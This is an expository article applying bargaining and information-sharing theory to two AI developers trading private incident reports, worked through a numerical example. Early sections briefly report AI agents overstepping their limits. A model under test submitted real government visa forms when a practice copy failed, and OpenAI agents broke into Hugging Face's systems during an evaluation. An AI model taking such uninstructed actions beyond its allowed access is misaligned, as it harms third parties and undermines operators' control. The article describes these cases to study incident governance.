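# Bargaining over shared AI incident reports that stay private until disclosed

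## The bargaining problem: two developers with private incident records

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator had set. AI developers often investigate such events internally, so each builds up a record that its competitors cannot read. A competitor might learn a good deal from that record and might have something useful to offer in return, but the two would have to agree on terms when neither knows exactly what the other is bringing. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining since the early 1970s, mostly with firms, buyers and sellers in mind. No published model appears to have applied the theory to AI developers.

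### What a record contains, and why a rival would want it

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a typical case, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

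Later that month three US agencies published a definition that covers cases like this one. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the core definition excludes cases where a model obeys a hacker's planted instructions. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

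A developer's *record* is the set of incident reports it holds, including near-misses, that the other developer has not yet seen. A full report has the logs (the prompts the model received, the text it produced, and the tools it used), the cause as far as investigators could establish it, a judgement of severity, and the fix. The fix saves a rival the work of finding one, and the logs let the rival check the diagnosis. From a severity score alone, the rival learns little except that something happened. Current practice on what to keep is loose enough that a coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed a common framework, under which participants would preserve detailed records of what went wrong (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026).

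A developer wants a rival's incident record mainly because developers build similar systems, which tend to fail in similar ways. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Once that became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). This is only one episode, and public news prompted the search, not a private exchange. Still, if developers can learn where to look from a news story, the logs behind it should be worth more to them.

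Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) reports that valuable operational knowledge remains inside individual companies, with no broadly adopted way to share it in confidence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has alleged in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control. If the allegation is anywhere near right, a single developer's record can include many more incidents than the best-known one.

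### Sharing with a rival and reporting to an authority

Information sharing involves much more bargaining than incident reporting. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes the two. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange in which participants both give and receive information, and between developers it is usually voluntary. The Forum's members have had a sharing agreement since March 2025. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a public authority. A specific event triggers it, and a law or an order usually requires it. The Forum adds that many near-misses will fall below any sensible threshold for mandatory reporting, and that voluntary channels suit them better.

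A developer that shares incident records with a rival can ask for something in exchange, while one that files a mandatory report with a regulator gets no record back and has little to negotiate. Bargaining theory therefore applies to sharing between developers, and reporting duties matter mainly because they affect how much incident information stays private.

Current rules leave developers a lot of discretion over what they disclose. No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, though some states have passed such laws, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer notes that it then put an official in charge of designing the process, but the Force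 is not a regulator. State laws also have gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union. As a result, companies decide how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). GovAI also finds that current regimes do not reliably turn incidents into safety improvements across the industry, so even a report that reaches an authority may not reach a competitor.

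### The running example

Two developers, A and B, each have a private incident record. A's record is either *general*, with failures that occur in many kinds of use, or *specialised*, with failures that mostly affect agents working alone for long periods. B's record covers either *short* tasks or *long*-running agents. If they pool their records, both can build better safeguards, and the total benefit depends on how well the records fit together.

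| | B's record: short tasks | B's record: long-running agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A's record: general** | $12M | $12M |
| **A's record: specialised** | $9M | $15M |

A general record is worth the same whichever record B has. A specialised record is worth more than a general one if B's record is about long-running agents, and less if it is about short tasks.

The numbers come from an example in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, a working paper by the economists de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), later published in the *American Economic Review* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2022). In the example, a laptop manufacturer whose other components are either old or new bargains with a chip supplier who will have either an old or a new chip ready when production starts. Only the labels differ here, with A replacing the manufacturer and B the supplier. "General"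 and "specialised" replace old and new components, and "short" and "long" replace the old and new chip. The theorems hold for any two bargainers who meet the assumptions, but the AI story is an illustration, and the dollar figures are not estimates of what anyone's incident record is worth.

Money is also a stand-in, since two AI developers may never pay each other cash for incident reports. They could instead bargain over hours of engineering help, early access to a fix, or the length of an embargo before either may publish. De Clippel and colleagues allow for bargaining over profits, prices, quantities or the timing of a service, and they describe each agreement only by how well off it leaves each party. The running example is stricter than their general theory because a dollar more for A is always a dollar less for B. Engineering hours come fairly close to that, but an embargo fits less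 well because an extra week of secrecy may hurt one side much more than it helps the other.

### What each developer knows, and when

A party's *type* is what it privately knows, in this case the content of its record. A's type is either general or specialised, and B's is either short or long. A *state* is a pair of types, one for each developer, so the four cells of the table are the four states. A party's *prior belief* is the probability it gives each state before reading its own record. A and B have the same prior, with all four states equally likely. A developer therefore learns nothing about the other's record by reading its own. A still gives short and long a probability of one half each, and B does the same for general and specialised.

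The developers negotiate at the *interim* stage, when each has read its own record but not the other's. *Ex post* means afterwards, when both records are open and everyone knows the state. The difference matters because what a developer expects from the same exchange depends on its own record. If B's record is about long-running agents, B knows at the interim stage that pooling will produce either $12M or $15M, an average of $13.5M. If B's record is about short tasks, the average is only $10.5M. For A the average is $12M with either record, but the total is certain if A's record is general and equally likely to be $9M or $15M if it is specialised. B's private record therefore affects the expected total, while A's affects only how uncertain that total is.

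Some uncertainty can remain even ex post, after both sides have disclosed their information. De Clippel and colleagues give the example of two oil firms, one with a survey of reserves and the other with a survey of how hard extraction would be. Pooling the surveys lets them pick the best site, but they still don't know how much oil it will yield. Likewise, two developers who had disclosed their records to each other would know better which safeguard to build, but not how many failures it would prevent.

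### If the talks fail

Each party's *disagreement payoff* is what it gets if there is no agreement, and de Clippel and colleagues set it to zero. The figures in the table count only what the exchange adds, so a developer with a payoff of zero still has its own record and whatever it can learn from it.

Setting the disagreement payoffs to zero comes with a more demanding assumption, that no possible agreement leaves either party worse off than disagreement in any state. De Clippel and colleagues call this assumption substantive, but say that many applications satisfy it and that it must hold if each party can still fall back on its disagreement payoff at the end. It is somewhat harder to defend for incident records. A supplier can decline to deliver a chip, but a developer cannot take back a report that its rival has already read, and if the report turns out to be damaging, the developer may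 be worse off than if it had made no deal.

The example also assumes that both sides know the disagreement payoffs. In practice, a developer that could repair a fault alone in a week loses less from failed talks than one that could not, and it may be the only party that knows this. Van Damme and Lang (2025), in *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information*, study the case where these payoffs are the only private information. They find that when the possible agreements trade one party's payoff against the other's at a constant rate, no procedure that is efficient in every state can make a party's expected payoff depend on its disagreement payoff. Under such a procedure, a developer would gain nothing extra from having a high disagreement payoff. In the running example, the private information is about the records instead.

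### Risk aversion and the Nash bargaining solution

A is *risk neutral*, meaning it values a gamble at its average payment. B is *risk averse*, meaning it prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. In the example, B's utility (how much it values an outcome) is the square root of the money it receives, in millions. If B faces a coin toss between $1M and $9M, the average payment is $5M, but B's average utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which it would also get from a certain $4M. B would therefore give up as much as $1M, on average, to avoid the gamble.

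Now suppose that both records are open and the total is M million dollars. The standard prediction for how two parties will split it is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs, measured in utility. If B receives y, then A receives M − y, and the product is

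(M − y) × √y.

Setting the derivative to zero gives M − y = 2y, so y = M/3. B gets a third of the total and A gets two thirds. With $12M to divide, A receives $8M and B receives $4M, and the product is 8 × 2 = 16. An equal split would give 6 × √6, or about 14.7.

If B were risk neutral too, each would get half. B gets less because B is risk averse. Starting from an equal split, an extra dollar raises B's utility by a smaller proportion than it raises A's, so moving some money from B to A increases the product. Intuitively, a cautious party has more to fear from a breakdown and settles for less.

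Nash showed that maximizing this product is the only rule that meets four conditions: no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off, parties in identical positions get identical payoffs, the units used to measure utility do not affect the outcome, and removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change it. But the rule assumes that both parties know what they are dividing, and at the interim stage A and B don't. They can sign a contingent contract, which fixes a separate outcome for each state, provided that somebody can eventually establish which state it is.

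### Two meanings of "verifiable"

A record is *verifiable* if the other party, or an arbiter, can check it after seeing it. B cannot pass off a record about short tasks as one about long-running agents, because anyone who checked the logs could tell the difference. Verifiability does not determine whether anyone gets to see the logs, and the literature makes two quite different assumptions about that.

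De Clippel and colleagues assume that private information becomes public or verifiable when the parties carry out the agreement. This is natural for a laptop, since production cannot start without revealing which chip the supplier has. Neither side can keep its type hidden at that point, so the contract needs no special terms to keep them honest.

The other assumption is that a record can be checked only if its holder discloses it. In *Bargaining with hard evidence*, Eso and Wallace analyse a buyer and a seller who receive verifiable evidence about the value of a good and can conceal it. Each discloses what favours its own side and conceals what would help the other, and they become suspicious of each other.

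Although carrying out an exchange of incident records consists of handing them over, it differs from the laptop case because a missing report may leave no trace, whereas a missing chip stops the production line. B could hand over thirty authentic reports and keep back a thirty-first, and all of A's checks on the thirty would succeed. To get close to the first assumption, the two developers would probably need an outside examiner who could search the underlying logs. Access of roughly that depth exists. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to internal resources that can include its monitoring systems and technical documentation. But their job is to assess OpenAI's safety, not to certify its incident record for a competitor.

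Some private knowledge cannot be verified in either sense. De Clippel and colleagues say their framework does not fit cases where the parties hold uncheckable beliefs about an outside event, such as future stock prices. A developer's hunch that its next model will misbehave is such a belief, and no contract can depend on it until the misbehavior appears in a log.

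## What rivals gain and lose by sharing incident reports

Two developers have something to bargain over only if they would gain more than they lose by exchanging their records. The main gains are fewer incidents and less duplicated investigation. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are informed opinion and don't measure how many incidents sharing prevents.

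Sharing a report can itself harm a firm, partly because the report can leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving CERT, a US government-sponsored centre that collects reports of software flaws. One security company cut its ties with CERT in 2003, claiming that the centre had passed its reports to potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted the details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. Such leaks can drive away customers, and firms also worry that a report shared in good faith will expose them to lawsuits.

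Sharing a report also weakens the developer's competitive position, because a rival that learns from it can sell a safer product and may also learn how capable the developer's models are.

### A sharing dilemma in numbers

Suppose reading a rival's report is worth $8 million to a developer. Disclosing its own report costs the developer $3 million in staff time, legal exposure and reputation, and another $2 million in business lost to the improved rival. These figures are invented and are the same for both developers. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, in millions of dollars.

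| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | −5, 8 |
| **A stays silent** | 8, −5 | 0, 0 |

Sharing lowers a developer's payoff by 5 whatever the other one does. If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 8 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A gets −5 by sharing and 0 by staying silent. So A stays silent either way, B reasons the same way, and each gets 0 instead of the 3 they would get if both shared. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies by the ordering T > R > P > S. The highest payoff comes from exploiting a cooperative partner (T, here 8), followed by mutual cooperation (R, 3), mutual refusal (P, 0) and being exploited (S, −5).

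A conditional agreement can solve the problem. If neither developer receives a report without handing over its own, the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 0 each, and both prefer 3. Currarini and Feri call this quid pro quo arrangement the contractual model in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, their survey of research on competing firms. In what they call the strategic model, each firm decides alone whether to disclose and receives what the others disclose either way. But a developer that already has its rival's report gains 5 by withholding its own, so the two must exchange reports at the same moment or use an intermediary that holds both.

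The records need not be equally useful. Suppose A's report is still worth 8 to B, but B's is worth only 4 to A. A straight swap would give B a gain of 3 and A a loss of 1. Since the total is still 2, B could pay A something between 1 and 3 and leave both better off. In general, let v be the value to a developer of its rival's record, and k the total cost to it of sharing its own. If payments are possible, an exchange produces a positive surplus when

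v(A) + v(B) > k(A) + k(B).

Without payments, v must exceed k for each developer separately, which is a stricter test. Currarini and Feri make the same distinction when they ask which sharing agreements are stable. They compare the pair's combined profits if firms can pay each other, and each firm's own profits if they can't.

### Free riding on a rival's safety work

The numbers above take the value of a report as given. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, derive it from what firms spend on security. In their model each of two firms spends an amount x and loses L if it suffers a breach. The probability P of a breach falls as the firm spends more. It also falls as the firm receives more from its rival, which shares a fraction θ of what its own spending has taught it. Each firm chooses x to minimise its expected total cost,

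P × L + x.

They therefore model the sharing of know-how, and an incident report that includes a diagnosis and a fix is a form of know-how.

In the simplest version, a rival's know-how is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on safety without sharing, and an outside body makes both share half of what they learn. Each then spends 6.67, because that plus half of the rival's 6.67 comes to 10. Each firm saves a third of its budget and is as safe as before.

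Under other assumptions, the level of security changes. In one of their formulas, the probability of a breach is 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where y is the know-how received. With L = 100, a firm on its own spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. If both firms share three quarters of what they learn, each spends 4 and the chance drops to 5%, so the expected total cost falls from 19 to 9. Gordon and colleagues also construct a case where a firm that receives know-how cuts its own spending so far that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still gains, because it saves more on security than it loses from extra breaches. The users of an AI system would be worse off in such a case, because they bear some of the harm from an incident and get none of the savings.

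All of this assumes that somebody enforces the sharing. If each firm chooses its own θ and announces it before either decides what to spend, cooperation collapses. In the first example, suppose one firm stops sharing while the other still shares half. The other firm receives nothing, so it goes back to spending 10. The first firm now receives 5 and has to spend only 5 itself, down from 6.67. When it shared, its rival spent less and so had less to share in return.

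Gordon and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the only equilibrium is for neither firm to share anything. If its rival shares nothing, a firm in the example spends 10 whether it shares or not, so it has no reason to withhold. The firm is indifferent because the model has no direct cost of disclosure and assumes that a firm's profits do not depend on whether its rival suffers a breach. They make the second assumption deliberately, and note that a firm that profited from its rival's breaches would have a further reason not to share. Adding even a small cost of disclosure, like the 3 in the sharing dilemma, makes zero sharing the only equilibrium.

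Their proposed remedy is to charge each firm for the other's actual losses, minus a fixed amount equal to the other's average losses under the best arrangement. Each firm then bears the full joint cost of its decisions and chooses to share, and the payments average out to zero. But the body running the scheme would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. For AI incidents, even verifying the losses would be difficult, since much of the harm may fall on outsiders.

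The cited evidence on what companies actually do is thin but discouraging. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an industry centre set up to share such information. Free riding would explain this, but so would fear of bad publicity.

### How competition changes the incentive

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion by including customers. Their two firms sell similar products. Each first chooses how much to invest in security, t, and what fraction of its security information to share, s, and then both set prices. A firm's security decisions, and its rival's, shift the demand for its product by

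t(own) − αt(rival) + d × t(rival) × s(rival) − g.

The first term represents customers' preference for a firm that invests in security, and the second represents the customers who leave when its rival invests more. The third is the benefit a firm gets from its rival's sharing, because customers trust a firm more if they know it is learning from others. The last term, g, is the damage from leaks, which grows as the firm shares more. The firms again share security know-how, and also news of their own breaches.

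If d is positive and α is not too large, sharing and investment are *strategic complements*, meaning that when one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both. Sharing also increases as the products become closer substitutes, because a firm's disclosures make customers more willing to buy from its rival. The rival can then raise its price, which eases the pressure on the firm's own price. This matters more when the products are very similar and a price war would be costly. The firms still share less than would maximise their joint profits, and the shortfall is larger when customers' interests are also counted. An exchange that is unprofitable for two developers could therefore still benefit the public.

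The hopeful result depends heavily on d. If customers do not reward a firm for learning from its rival, firms do not share. The model also assumes that the first small amount of sharing brings in more than it costs. Gal-Or and Ghose find a weaker incentive to share when the information lowers the rival's cost per sale, because the rival then cuts its prices. This case may be more realistic for AI developers, since a company that runs a model for more customers should expect more incidents.

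A recent model of AI firms makes it possible to put numbers on that loss. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of safety accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and both the provider and the firms can invest in preventing them. With two firms, each one's profit before fixed costs is proportional to the square of

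(2 − γ − 2c(own) + γc(rival)) / (4 − γ²),

where c is a firm's cost per unit, including accidents, and γ measures how similar the two products are, from 0 to 1. A firm's profit rises when its rival's costs rise.

The formula can be applied to the sharing of incident reports, which Tsoy does not study. Suppose unit costs start at 0.4, a rival's report would cut them to 0.3, γ is 0.5, and each firm earns 100 if neither shares. If both share, each earns 136. If only one shares, it earns 89 and its silent rival earns 149. The sharing dilemma therefore appears in an ordinary market model even without legal costs or damage to reputation. Raising γ to 0.9 cuts the lone sharer's profit to 75, but each firm still earns 136 if both share. On these assumptions, closer competition makes unconditional sharing riskier but doesn't change the proportional gain from a conditional agreement.

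In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of the accidents it prevents. A required minimum level of safety raises investment but lowers profits, and a strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy reports that weak regulation can reduce safety in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), but that model has only one provider and one firm. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and concentrates on everyday errors that more training data can reduce, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that breaks into another company's systems.

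### Why the older models disagree

Economists studied information sharing between competitors long before they applied that work to security, and their early results seemed to conflict. In the model in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985), each firm receives a private signal about demand and then decides how much to produce. In the model's only equilibrium, no firm shares its signal. In other models, where firms had private information about their own costs, sharing was profitable.

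Raith (1996) built a general model that includes nearly all the earlier ones as special cases. Currarini and Feri trace the disagreement to what the rival learns. The sharing firm always gains if the rival learns about the sharing firm's costs or demand. If the rival learns about its own costs or demand, the effect depends on whether the firms compete on price or output. When they compete on price, a rival that learns demand is strong raises its price, which helps the sharing firm. When they compete on output, the rival produces more just when the market is most valuable, and the sharing firm loses.

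Whether sharing is profitable also depends on the type of agreement. Firms that face the same uncertain demand and compete on output would not disclose on their own, but a quid pro quo exchange can still be profitable if their products are different enough. Raith's condition is that product similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, must be less than 2/(n + 1) for n firms. The limit is two thirds for two firms and one third for five.

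A rival can usually learn something about its own systems from an incident report, because they may have the same fault. This is the case where sharing can either help or hurt the firm that shares. But firms in these models use the information only to improve forecasts of demand or costs, not to repair anything, so the models fit news that a fault will delay a competitor's product launch better than instructions for fixing the fault. The firms also decide whether to share before they see their information, so their decision reveals nothing about what they know. A and B have already read their records when they negotiate, so these results are a better guide to a standing agreement signed before any incident than to their negotiation.

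### When a report reveals a rival's capabilities

Sharing can help a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) raises a different concern, that rivals who know more about each other may take more risks. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting precautions makes a team faster. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Another parameter, enmity, measures how much a team dislikes losing. At 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

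With two teams, enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the model gives no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees its rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, mainly weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is even weaker.

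More information can sometimes reduce the risk. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public, although complete ignorance is still safest at 50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could build trust and reduce enmity, which lowers the risk in all three cases.

The information in their model is only about capability, and learning it does not make safety easier to achieve. An incident report can reveal capabilities and also help a rival improve safety. The logs of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would show a rival how containment failed and how good the agents were at breaking into systems. A developer could remove the evidence of skill before sharing the logs, but the rival might need those entries to check the explanation of the failure. The case for sharing is therefore strongest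 when a report can teach prevention without showing what the model could do.

### When an exchange leaves one side worse off

The bargaining theory of de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen requires both parties to do at least as well as they would under disagreement in every state, so a surplus that is positive only on average is not enough. A small change to the sharing dilemma shows how incident records might break this condition. Suppose A's record is always worth 8 to B, but B's record is worth 8 to A if the two developers' systems share a fault and nothing otherwise. The two cases are equally likely, and each developer still loses 5 by sharing its own record.

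If there is a shared fault, an exchange gives each developer 3. If there isn't, B gains 3 and A loses 5, for a total of −2. The average total is still +2, so both might agree to an exchange in which B pays A 2 in advance, which gives each an average gain of 1. But when there is no shared fault, A ends up 3 worse off than if the talks had failed. No payment between them can spare both a loss in that case, because their combined result is negative.

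If B's record were worth 4 to A in the bad state, the total payoff there would be +2, and an extra payment from B in that state alone could leave both better off. The developers could satisfy the condition by considering only agreements that include such a payment. A later leak doesn't by itself violate the condition. Payoffs in each state are averages over the remaining uncertainty, so the expected loss from disclosure already includes the risk of a leak.

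An exchange that would lose money is hard to cancel in time, because a developer normally finds out what its rival's report is worth by reading it, and by then disclosure has already done most of its harm to the rival. The problem is probably worst for serious incidents. A report of one may greatly help the developer that reads it and still harm its owner more, through lawsuits or by revealing what the owner's models can do.

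An outside examiner could read both developers' records first and tell them only whether an exchange would be worthwhile. If the answer was no, neither would see the other's reports or learn much about them. They would still have to trust the examiner not to leak the reports, and leaks were the complaint against CERT in 2003.

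## Contracts that depend on what the records show

An examiner who reads both records could do more than approve or block an exchange. A and B could sign a contingent contract, which sets a price in advance for each thing the examiner might find. They could sign it before either knows what the other's record contains.

Formally, let t stand for the state (A's type and B's type together), and let U(t) be the set of payoff pairs the two could reach in that state. A contingent contract u picks one pair, (uA(t), uB(t)), out of U(t) for every t. In the running example B's utility is the square root of its money, so giving B a utility of b costs b² million dollars. A pair (a, b) therefore belongs to U(t) if neither number is negative and

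a + b² ≤ M(t),

where M(t) is the total benefit in that state. If A keeps whatever B doesn't get, the whole contract comes down to four payments to B.

An obvious way to choose the four payments is to apply the Nash bargaining solution separately in each state. The result is the *ex post Nash contract*. B's Nash share is a third, so the contract looks like this, with A's money first and then B's, in millions of dollars:

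| | B's record: short tasks | B's record: long-running agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A's record: general** | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |
| **A's record: specialised** | 6, 3 | 10, 5 |

At the interim stage A knows its row and B knows its column. Each judges the contract by its expected payoff over the two cells that are still possible. For A this is

E[uA | tA] = Σ p(tB | tA) × uA(tA, tB),

with the sum running over B's types. A expects $8M with either record. If the record is general the $8M is certain, and if it is specialised A gets $6M or $10M with equal probability.

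Because the two developers' failures are probably similar, an A with a specialised record might think that B's record is more likely to be about long-running agents, instead of assuming equal odds. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen show in their *Online Appendix* that the theory can handle unequal odds, because expected payoffs depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state. If A gives one of B's types a probability of 0.8, the analyst can reset it to 0.5 and multiply A's payoff in that state by 1.6 without changing any decision.

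Contingent contracts are much older than this theory. Options and futures are familiar examples, but they usually depend on something neither side knows yet, such as next year's wheat price. De Clippel and colleagues credit Robert Wilson with first extending the idea, in 1978, to people who each already have some of the relevant information. Wilson was studying the *core* of an exchange economy, meaning the allocations that no group of traders could improve on by dealing among themselves. De Clippel and Minelli brought his framework into bargaining theory in 2004.

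### If nobody could ever check the records

Under the ex post Nash contract, B gets $3M or $4M if its record is about short tasks, and $4M or $5M if it is about long-running agents. If nobody could check the record, B would always claim it was about long-running agents. A contract that relied on B's word would have to satisfy an *incentive constraint*, which means that no type may gain by posing as another.

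In the running example this constraint is severe. B's record affects neither how B values money nor what it believes about A, so both types of B would pick the same claim from any schedule of cash payments, and the contract would have to be worth the same to both. A flat payment of $3.99M would work, and would leave A with an average of $8.01M whichever record A has. Secrecy wouldn't shrink the total here, but it would stop A from paying more for a more useful record.

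The example is an easy case because an exchange is worthwhile in all four states and both parties know it. When the parties are unsure whether there is anything to gain, hidden information can prevent worthwhile exchanges. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved the standard result in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. A seller owns one object that a buyer may want. Both are risk neutral, and each knows only its own value for the object. Each value is drawn independently from its own interval, with positive probability density throughout. If the interiors of the two intervals overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, unless a buyer or seller with some possible value expects to lose by taking part or an outsider puts in money.

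The theorem covers every possible procedure because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a broker could ask each party for its value in confidence and then make the moves that party would have made. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original play would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for brokers to whom the parties report honestly.

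*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a proof that shows why the broker runs a deficit. To ensure that the parties trade whenever there is a gain and that each does best by being honest, the broker in effect has to give each party the whole gain from trade. Trade produces that gain only once, so the broker must give out twice as much as trade produces. It could charge entry fees to cover the deficit, but a party of the least favourable type will stay away if the fee exceeds what it expects to make.

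The same reasoning applies to the sale of a single incident report, if the seller's "value" is what disclosure would cost it. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $1M, and each side knows only its own figure. If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gain would be about $167,000. A seller whose cost is $1M expects no gain, and neither does a buyer who values the report at 0, so the broker can't charge either side an entry fee. Full efficiency therefore requires a subsidy that also averages about $167,000.

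Without a subsidy, the two can do no better on average than a simple auction that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the linear equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, the seller asks for 0.517 and the buyer bids 0.483, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of 0.2.

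In general they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The probability density of a gain of size g is 1 − g, so the average gain they realise is

∫ g(1 − g) dg, from g = 1/4 to g = 1, which equals 9/64.

This is about 84% of the possible 1/6. About 44% of worthwhile sales don't happen, but the loss is only 16% because those sales are the least valuable ones. Ausubel and colleagues point out that when such a sale fails, both sides can tell from the two prices that they would gain from trading. The procedure works only if they can commit to walking away anyway, which is hard for two companies that will still be in contact afterwards.

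Efficient trade can be possible when some of the theorem's assumptions don't hold. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces a sale exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. The running example also has only two types on each side, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it directly. Ausubel and colleagues report that efficient trade may be possible when the two values are correlated, and that the inefficiency falls quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are risk averse enough, and argues that realistic levels of risk aversion can suffice.

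The losses can be much larger, though, when the seller knows something that affects the object's value to the buyer. A used car is the classic case, which the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970, and an incident record is surely another. Suppose that keeping a record private is worth s to its holder, that s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $1M, and that the record is worth 1.5s to a rival. A sale is always worthwhile, and the average gain is $250,000. But if the rival offers a price p, only holders with s below p accept. Their average s is p/2, so the records on offer are worth only 0.75p to the rival on average, and it can expect to lose money at any price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other procedure does better. There is no trade at all unless the record is worth at least twice as much to the rival as to its holder.

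If an examiner can establish s, the two can agree on a price of 1.25s, set once the examiner has read the record. The sale then always goes through, and each side gains 0.25s. Being able to verify s raises the realised gain from nothing to the full $250,000.

De Clippel and colleagues assume verifiable types, so their theory has no incentive constraints, and a contract can use any payoffs that are feasible in each state. For AI developers, this assumption fits the content of the logs much better than it fits the cost of disclosing them. An examiner can't learn from a log what a developer privately estimates a lawsuit would cost it. If that estimate could determine whether an exchange is worthwhile or harmful, A and B again face the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite described, even with perfectly verifiable reports.

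### Efficiency before and after the records are open

Because the records can be checked, A and B can sign a very wide range of contracts, some of them wasteful. Whether a contract counts as wasteful depends on the stage at which people judge their own welfare. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in that stage and in whether incentive constraints count. For A and B, the incentive constraints don't apply, and the interim and ex post stages matter most.

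A contract x is *interim efficient* if there is no other feasible contract u with

E[ui | ti] ≥ E[xi | ti] for every type of both parties,

and a strict inequality for at least one type. In the running example there are four types to satisfy, two for each developer. All four count, although only two of them are actually at the table, because neither party knows which type it is facing.

A contract is *ex post efficient* if, in every state, no other outcome makes one party better off without hurting the other. When the parties are dividing money, this means they divide all of it.

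Any interim efficient contract between A and B is also ex post efficient. If it weren't, some change to the contract in a single state would give one party more without giving the other less. That change would raise the expected payoff of a type that might be in that state and lower nobody's, so the original contract would not have been interim efficient.

This argument assumes the parties can change the outcome in one state alone, which incentive constraints can prevent. In the sale of a single report with hidden values, trading when the gain from trade is 0.2 would help both sides, but a procedure that allowed it would change how everyone bids. The best available procedure is therefore not ex post efficient.

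Holmstrom and Myerson also give an example showing that incentive constraints can lead everyone involved to reject an efficient rule in favour of another. They call a rule *durable* if it can resist this. De Clippel and colleagues note that every interim efficient contract is durable in their setting.

A contract can share out every dollar in every state and still be wasteful at the interim stage, because the parties might all prefer to give up something in one state in return for something in another. Checking each state separately can't reveal such a trade. The ex post Nash contract is wasteful in this way.

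### What B's gamble costs

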